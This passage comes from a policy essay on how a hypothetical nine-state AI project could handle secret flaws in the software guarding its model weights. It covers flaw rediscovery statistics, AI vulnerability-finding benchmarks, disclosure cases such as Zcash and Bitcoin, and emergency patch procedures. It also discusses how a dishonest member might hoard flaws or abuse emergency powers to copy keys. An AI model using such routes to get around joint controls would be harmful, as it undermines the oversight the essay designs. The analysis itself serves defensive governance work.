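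Microsoft had released the patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given them years to do so.

A state can also expose a secret flaw by using it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used a version of related NSA tools since March 2016, before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after observing an NSA attack.

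A member that keeps a flaw in the enforcement software secret takes similar risks. A thief who breaks into its intelligence service could learn of the flaw and use it to steal the weights, which partly belong to that member. This gives a cautious member some reason to report the flaw, but probably not a member that expects to use it soon.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The case for hoarding flaws depends largely on how long they stay secret. The best-known estimate comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, in which Ablon analysed 207 exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw) covering the years 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group whose work resembled that of a government agency.

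Some of the flaws were still secret when the research ended, so a simple average of the known lifetimes would have been too short. Ablon instead used a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and estimated an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years.

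To measure rediscovery, Ablon divided the period into intervals. At the end of each interval, she counted the flaws in the group's stock that somebody else had found and published, then removed them before starting the next. The median share rediscovered was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even American reviewers acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose.

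Ablon could count only discoveries that became public. If a rival government had also found a flaw and kept it secret, the flaw would still have looked unknown to others.

Herr and colleagues reached higher estimates of rediscovery using public records. They examined 2,679 flaws, most of them severe, in four programs and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Share reported by more than one party |
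|---|---|---|
| Android, for phones | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome, a web browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

In Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries happened within a month. People have little reason to report a flaw once its fix is public, so the records miss later discoveries. They also miss some early ones. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. But some of the recorded rediscoveries may not have been independent, because researchers watch each other's work and search where others have found flaws.

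RAND's sample resembles the flaws a skilled intelligence service would hold, while the other study's reports to software makers include many that such a service would never use. The rate for the enforcement software could be higher than in either study, since eight governments would be deliberately searching one small program. Both studies also predate AI systems that can search code well.

### What AI has changed

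*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts 89,749 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among flaws whose code could be dated, finders reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Fewer than 3% of the entries name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool at all, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

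Different people also seem to be finding the same flaws more often. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any flaw they find with an AI model as already public.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on twelve parts of Windows without giving them source code or hints. The 84 searches took about a day each and cost $26,000 in total. Together, the models found 58 of 228 flaws (about a quarter) that Microsoft repaired over the following nine months. At most 11% of the models' findings could have come from repairs that were public before the models finished training or were released.

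Together, the models found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. A state that finds a flaw with one model therefore can't assume that every other model will find it too.

In other tests, models had to find particular known flaws. In May, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported results for six flaws linked to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. With three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. In July, *HoF-Bench* (2026) reported much better results for models without such access restrictions. The best of them found 65 of 95 flaws in four passes, and ten models together found 84 over forty passes. AI had originally discovered all 95 flaws, so the test left out flaws that AI cannot find.

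The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that AI's autonomous cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). At that pace it would grow almost sixfold in a year, and any fixed yearly rate of rediscovery would soon be out of date.

A state with exclusive access to the strongest model can still find flaws that others can't. According to Lbath and colleagues, the institute and the research group Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download are 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones. If a better model is its only advantage, a state that keeps a flaw secret may therefore have months before others catch up, rather than the years RAND's figures suggested.

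### Eight other searchers

Suppose one member hoards a flaw and each of the other eight has a chance *p* of finding it in a given year. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Each state's yearly chance | Somebody else finds it within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 20% | 83% | More than 99% |

We can't use the historical rates directly in the formula, because they measure the chance that anyone reports the same flaw. If eight searchers each had an equal chance, the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found would mean only 1.7% for each. The Windows results make 20% plausible for a state that searches hard with current AI, but the audits should already have removed the easiest flaws from the members' software.

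Independence means that one state's failure to find the flaw does not change the next state's chance of finding it. If all eight used the same AI model and it always gave the same answers, they would all find the flaw or all miss it, and the 83% would fall to 20%. If four states used one such model and four used another, it would be 36%. Real models vary between runs, so the actual figure lies between these and 83%. In the *HoF-Bench* tests, a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four passes.

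Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose each state has a 40% chance of finding an easy flaw and no chance of finding a hard one, and half of all flaws are easy. The average chance is still 20%, but others find only 49% of the flaws within a year. A clever state that hoards flaws would report the easy ones, which others are about to find anyway, and keep the hard ones secret.

A second state that finds the flaw may also keep it secret. If each state has a 20% chance of finding the flaw but reports only half of what it finds, the chance of a report within a year is 57%, compared with 83% if states report everything they find.

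### A duty that is hard to enforce

The treaty could require every member to report, within 24 hours, any flaw that might release the key, the weights or computing power without proper approval. The reporting state could immediately put a hash of its report in the transparency log, to record the date without revealing the flaw.

The members would first have to define when a state knows about a flaw. Companies face the same difficulty under the EU's law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the duty depends on what a manufacturer knows, and advises companies to decide what counts as becoming aware and who makes that judgement. An intelligence service might have an AI system list suspected flaws and leave the list unread. The treaty could close this gap by counting the reporting deadline from when a person or a program first produces a working demonstration of the flaw.

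Even a clearly defined breach is hard to prove. When a state keeps a flaw secret, nothing changes in the data centre, so attestation reports and logs look normal, and the evidence is on computers in that state's territory. If another state later reports the flaw, the first can say its experts missed it.

This excuse is believable because searchers often inspect flawed code without noticing the flaw. Kim and colleagues counted 110 cases in which a model found a Windows flaw that still worked on the newer version. In 77 of them, another model had inspected the same function by the same stage of its search but never reported a flaw there.

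A good record of reporting flaws is weak evidence that a member state isn't hiding any. Ablon advised attackers to keep a few flaws in reserve for each software package, because any one of them may become useless. A member could report two flaws, earn the other members' trust and keep a third secret.

Proof that a state hid a flaw would most likely come from a leak or a spy. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to get around the controls and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. But an agency that names its source may lose it, and if it withholds the source, the accused state will call the evidence a fabrication.

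Penalties are weak because a breach is hard to prove. If the chance of proving one is 2%, a penalty has to be more than 50 times the expected gain to deter a state. A penalty that large is hard to imagine when the gain might be control of the most advanced AI.

Severe penalties can also discourage late reports. A state that has kept a flaw secret for a month may want to report it after a change of government, but will stay silent if it expects to lose its vote. The members should treat late voluntary reports leniently and reserve the heaviest penalties for exploiting a flaw, which is more likely than concealment to leave evidence in the logs.

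### Making a secret flaw less useful

The members can rarely prove that a state is hoarding flaws, so they would do better to shorten the time a hoarded flaw stays usable and limit what a state can do with it.

**Shared bounties** would pay people who report flaws. Herr and colleagues note that malicious buyers almost always offer more than a software maker, and no bounty would tempt a government that hopes to control the project. Bounties would help by bringing in more searchers. If twenty outside teams joined the eight states, and each of the 28 had an independent 5% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would rise from 34% to 76%. Aarne and Petrie would also give researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, to test the hardware. The members would have to show outsiders the source code, and an outsider could secretly sell a flaw to a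 member, so the bounties should be generous and paid quickly.

**Joint search teams** make it harder for one state to keep a discovery from the others. The members could run AI searches on shared machines that send every result to all nine states at the same time. They should use several models, because in the *HoF-Bench* tests, twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. The searches should also be long, because GPT-6 Sol, the most successful model in the Windows tests, found 43 of its 116 flaws in the last third of its budget.

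A joint team can't stop a state from searching for flaws at home with a better model. But the members should require a joint search before a new version enters service, and they can repeat it whenever a stronger model becomes available. It is not known whether repeated searches eventually run out of flaws to find in large programs. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Repeated searches have a better chance of finding all the flaws in an approval checker of a few thousand lines than in a program as large as Windows.

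The members can also reduce the number of flaws by using memory-safe programming languages, which prevent a program from reading or writing outside its assigned memory. The share of Android's flaws that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as its developers moved new code to such languages. Occasionally rewriting code helps too, because it may remove a hoarded flaw by accident. The state hoarding the flaw might vote against the rewrite, but that vote wouldn't prove it was hoarding, since a state might also vote no to avoid new bugs.

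**Diverse implementations** limit the damage from a flaw that nobody reports. Each state's key service counts the approvals before it releases a share, and each state could write its own version of that program. A host that knew a flaw in Canada's version would get one extra share. It would need flaws in five other states' versions to run the model without their approval, whereas a single flaw would be enough if all nine used the same code.

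Programs written by different people can still contain the same mistake, especially if they were written with the same AI model. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which three versions written by AI achieved only 43% of the benefit that fully independent versions would have given. The states should therefore use different programmers, languages and AI models, and no team should see another's code before finishing its own.

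Running diverse versions doesn't help in the same way with the program that assembles the key in the data centre. If three versions each handled the whole key, a flaw in any one could leak it. The members need this program to be short, proved correct where possible, and repeatedly searched for flaws by people who don't answer to the host.

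## Emergency repairs under joint control

An ordinary update to the enforcement software takes most of a month, which is too long to leave a serious flaw unfixed. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail. A working attack was public within 24 hours, and reports of real attacks followed by the next day, according to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026).

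A repair also shows where the flaw is. Suppose a new version adds one line that rejects job files longer than 4,096 bytes. Anyone who compares it with the old version can guess that a longer file would help an attacker on machines without the repair. In the joint project, nine governments receive the source code of every update, and whichever receives it first has a head start in exploiting the flaw.

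Even a private warning about a flaw can lead to an attack. In 2017 the developers of Monero, a cryptocurrency, told related projects about a flaw that let people create coins from nothing. Almost immediately, somebody exploited the flaw to create 693 million coins in Bytecoin, one of those projects.

### Voting on a fix that nobody can check

Reviewers on the Internet Computer normally rebuild new versions of the software before voting, but they can't do this for security fixes. Under DFINITY's *Security Patch Policy and Procedure*, voters see the hash of the repaired software but not its source code. DFINITY, which writes the fixes, reveals the details ten days after the whole network has installed the fix, which leaves time to return to the old version if something goes wrong. The details aren't published automatically, so voters also have to trust DFINITY to release them.

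Voters may not have to wait long to check an emergency fix. DFINITY's *NNS Update 2024-05-15* (2024) describes a fix that went live without the three days DFINITY usually allows before it votes. DFINITY published the source code shortly afterwards, so voters had to trust DFINITY for about an hour at most before they could check the code themselves.

DFINITY's *Security hotfix* promised details of another fix only after the rollout. Seven reviewers from two outside teams posted reasons for their votes. With no code to discuss, all seven cited the policy. An attacker who controlled DFINITY's release process could therefore avoid review by calling a malicious update a security fix. The voters could restore the old version once they found out, but a joint AI project could not recover model weights copied in the meantime.

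### Two secrets at Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses mathematical proofs to check payments without revealing the amounts. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind it, found a mistake that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins unnoticed. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that four insiders kept the mistake secret. They hid the repair in an upgrade on 28 October, warned two other affected projects on 13 November, and told the public on 5 February 2019. They didn't even tell their own director of security until after the upgrade, according to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019).

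For eight months, everyone else had to trust that none of the four would use the flaw or leak it. The company saw no sign of counterfeiting but conceded it couldn't be certain. A rival project, Bitcoin Private, got no warning and was apparently still vulnerable when the flaw became public.

If one member of the joint project handled a flaw this way, the other eight could not tell whether it was being cautious or hoarding the flaw. Yet disguised repairs are accepted practice elsewhere. Input Output, which develops the cryptocurrency Cardano, has a written policy that the description of a fix should be vague or even misleading. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* suggests that programmers who have to test a security patch on shared servers could present it as a performance improvement. The nine members should ban such disguises. Their auditors check whether each change does what its author says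 it does, and an author who is allowed to lie about a repair could use the same lie to hide a back door.

In 2018 few people knew the cryptography well enough to find the mistake. By 2026 AI tools had made flaws much cheaper to find, and Zcash's developers repaired a second one in about four days. The forum notice *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* gives the dates:

- **29 May:** Taylor Hornby, an independent researcher, reported that Orchard, the newest of Zcash's private payment systems, could accept invalid transactions.
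- **30 May:** Three engineers confirmed the flaw and told their chief executive.
- **31 May:** The team began privately telling miners, who run the network, and exchanges that an upgrade was coming.
- **1–2 June:** An emergency update switched Orchard off.
- **3 June:** A second update repaired the flaw and switched Orchard back on.

The team switched Orchard off first because a direct repair would have revealed too much about the flaw to anyone with the new code. The miners had to take the reason for the shutdown on trust, but the first update could do nothing except stop payments. Asking them to install such a limited update is much safer than asking them to install an unexplained repair.

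The haste caused trouble. The first attempt to switch Orchard off failed, and the second came about two hours late. After the repair, users reported that some wallets no longer worked and that several exchanges were still on the old version.

Zcash also counts the coins that enter and leave each payment system, so large-scale counterfeiting would show up if more coins left Orchard than had entered it. The count showed no such excess. Developers still planned another upgrade to confirm the total, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply*. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* reported that they were aiming for late July.

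### Bitcoin's partial warning

Bitcoin's developers tried disclosing only part of what they knew about a serious flaw. On 17 September 2018 an anonymous reporter told a few of them that the flaw could crash the program. Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) records that less than three hours later one developer, Matt Corallo, realised it could also let a miner spend the same coins twice and so create new ones. An earlier attempt to speed up the program had removed the check that prevented this.

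The developers announced only the crash, which was serious enough to make people upgrade. They published the patch about seven hours after the report, and finished programs were available the next evening. Miners and businesses had to trust that the announcement was complete, but it left out part of the flaw. That part stayed secret for three days, until somebody described the full flaw on a public forum. Another person found it independently the same day.

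Nobody exploited the flaw on the main Bitcoin network. After the disclosure, somebody exploited it on the test network, and some computers that hadn't upgraded crashed, according to Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*.

A partial warning would work badly among nine teams of auditors. They would all have the same code as Corallo's counterparts and could find what the warning left out within hours. Those that did would have a head start over the teams that believed the warning. However, one precaution by the developer Greg Maxwell is worth copying. He recorded a timestamped hash of a test that demonstrated the worse flaw, so he could later prove when the team had known about it.

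### Embargoes among Linux distributions

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date, so that several suppliers can prepare repairs. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for two private mailing lists on which Linux distributions receive early warnings. An embargo may last up to 14 days, though preferably less than seven. Recipients may tell only colleagues who need to know, may use the information only to protect their users, and must report and investigate any leak. For the 44 flaws reported from January to July 2025, the median embargo was seven days and the longest was 20, according to Openwall.

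Everyone else runs the flawed software during that week and has to trust the people on the lists. A joint AI project probably could not join them, because a distribution can join only if it has users outside its own organisation. If the project's machines ran Linux, its members would learn of many flaws on the same day as attackers.

Embargoes have also become less reliable. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag on 30 April 2026 and planned to disclose it on 12 May. On 7 May a third party published a working attack, and Kim released the details that day, before distributions had patches ready (The Record, *Dirty Frag*). In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) reports working out one of the published attacks from a fix already in Linux's public source code, and denies that it came from a leak.

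*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to stop embargoing flaws found with AI because others could easily find them too. GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, has cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30. Its maintainers usually either fixed a flaw within three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*.

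These distributions can't switch off their users' computers while they prepare a repair, but the nine members of the joint project can stop its machines by no longer releasing key shares. If they do this before they share details of the flaw, a state that learns of it will have no running machine to exploit.

### What a rushed update can break

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update, a data file that helped the company's program recognise new attacks, made the program try to read a 21st value where only 20 existed. The program ran in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the computers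 by hand.

CrowdStrike normally tested new versions of its program in stages, and customers could delay installing them. It sent data files through a faster process, to all customers at once. The company has since started releasing these files in stages too.

A hurried repair can also introduce a new vulnerability. In an exchange quoted in Schaumann's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026), Kim said that a patch for Dirty Frag had accidentally made another attack possible for about nine days, although others in the exchange disputed this.

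The nine members should therefore install even an urgent repair on a few machines first. Ten are enough to reveal a fault that crashes every machine. If a fault affects 5% of machines, a trial on ten has a 40% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a trial on 100 has a 99% chance. In other systems, installing a repair in stages leaves the remaining machines exposed while they wait. In the joint project, the waiting machines would have no key, so the members would lose only computing time. A failed update could be far more disruptive, because inspectors from several states might have to be present each time a technician opened a sealed server.

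### Emergency powers and their abuse

The members could speed up repairs in several ways, each of which gives a dishonest state an opening.

| Design | What a dishonest user could gain | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group can pause or restrict the machines | Stops a rival's job at a critical moment | Short pauses and a yearly allowance |
| Fewer signatures, with automatic expiry | Installs a malicious checker and copies the key before it expires | Keep the threshold at six |
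| Sealed source code, opened after a fixed time | Hides a back door in a genuine repair | Let national reviewers read it before the vote |
| National reviewers on call | Learns the flaw and attacks before the repair | Pause the machines before sharing details |
| A reduced mode until the full vote | Blocks the vote because the permitted jobs suit it | Make the reduced mode expire |

The power to pause is the safest one to give a small group. The group should be able to sign only commands that the members have already audited, such as "release no keys" or "refuse this type of job". It should not be able to install new code, because the updater can't tell whether new code only restricts the machines. Aarne and Petrie discuss a promise that later rules will only become more permissive, but emergency powers need a promise that they will only make the rules stricter.

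Suppose each of the nine states can order a six-hour pause twice a year. If all of them did, the project would lose 108 hours, or about 1.2% of the year. Suppose also that any three states together can extend a pause to seven days, and that each state can sign two extensions a year. Three hostile states could then stop the project for 14 days a year. Four can already stop every new job by withholding their approval.

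Requiring fewer signatures for an emergency repair would save little time. Even if four states could install one, the updated machines would get no key until six states' key services accepted the new version. The services could accept emergency versions automatically, but then four states could install a program that copied the key within minutes, so making those versions expire after a week wouldn't help. It is better to keep six signatures and collect them faster. Each government could authorise a duty officer in advance and provide a separate emergency signing key that works only for versions that expire soon.

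If a supplier refuses to show a repair's source code to all nine states before the machines have it, sealed source code might be acceptable. The members could choose three of the other eight states by lot to read the code immediately. If three of the eight were the supplier's accomplices, the chance of choosing all three would be 1 in 56. The supplier would also log the code's hash and give every state an encrypted copy. The decryption key would be split so that any five states could open the copy after ten days. The supplier could then neither change the code nor refuse to reveal it.

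Governments can afford to keep reviewers on call. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, plus cover for holidays.

**A reduced mode** suits flaws in one replaceable part. Zcash switched off Orchard while other payments continued. The joint project could refuse the affected type of job file and run other jobs with the usual six approvals. If the flaw is in the program that assembles the key, no job is safe and the only sensible response is to stop them all.

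### From report to ratification

Suppose a Dutch team discovers that a specially made job file can copy model weights into a job's results. The current software is version 7, and the project has data centres in several countries.

| Time | What happens | Signatures | Who knows the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The Netherlands logs a hash of its report and orders a pause, and the key services stop releasing shares | 1 | The Netherlands |
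| 1 hour | Running jobs save their progress in encrypted form, and the machines erase their keys | None | The Netherlands |
| 2 hours | All nine on-call teams receive the report at the same moment; two repeat the attack on a test machine, and three states extend the pause | 3 | Nine on-call teams |
| 2–14 hours | Engineers from three states write version 8, while the other teams review it and try to break it | None | Nine on-call teams |
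| 14–20 hours | Nine states and the official builder compare builds; members sign and log a release that expires after 30 days | 6 | Nine on-call teams |
| 20–32 hours | Ten machines install version 8, then a tenth of each site, then the rest | None | Nine on-call teams |
| 32–36 hours | Every machine attests, and jobs resume | None | Nine on-call teams |
| By day 30 | The full audit ends and the members vote on ratification | 6 | All audit teams |

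These times are a target for a small, well-rehearsed program. A flaw in chip firmware could take weeks to fix, since the manufacturer might be the only one able to repair it.

At first, the Netherlands tells the other states only that it has found a serious flaw. It could have used the flaw before reporting it, so the others should examine its recent jobs as closely as everyone else's.

A host could block the pause order before it reaches the machines, so their regular check with the log's witnesses should run every hour and also confirm that no pause is in force. A machine that gets no answer should erase its key. This works only if enough witnesses are honest and withhold their signatures during a pause.

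If the builds don't match, the machines stay paused until the members find out why. The pause wastes computing time, but the members could lose the weights if they release the key to an unexplained binary.

To confirm the repair, every machine on the members' list must attest that it runs version 8 and can no longer return to version 7. Petrie would ask chip owners for the same evidence after a firmware repair. If a site has 4,000 listed machines and 3,990 pass, the remaining ten get no key shares, whether they are broken, missing or still running the old software. Jobs can resume on the machines that passed without the states having to accept the host's explanation for the other ten.

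Attestation can't show whether anyone used the flaw before the pause. The nine teams would have to search the stored job files for signs of the attack and compare the amount of data that left each site with the amount the approved jobs should have produced. Like Zcash's count of its coins, this comparison might reveal a large theft without showing how it happened. If someone has already stolen the weights, version 8 protects only later models.

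Ratification replaces the temporary release with an ordinary, fully audited one. If the audit finds a problem in version 8, the members pause again and prepare version 9. If they can't agree, version 8 expires on day 30, and the machines enter the fallback mode that releases no keys. The machines can't go back to version 7 because nine governments now know about its flaw.

Four states could force this shutdown by refusing to ratify. A bigger danger is that a state adds an unrelated change to the emergency version, expecting the others to ratify it rather than lose the use of their machines. The members should require the repair to change only what is needed to fix the flaw, and let any state insist that other changes go through the ordinary procedure.
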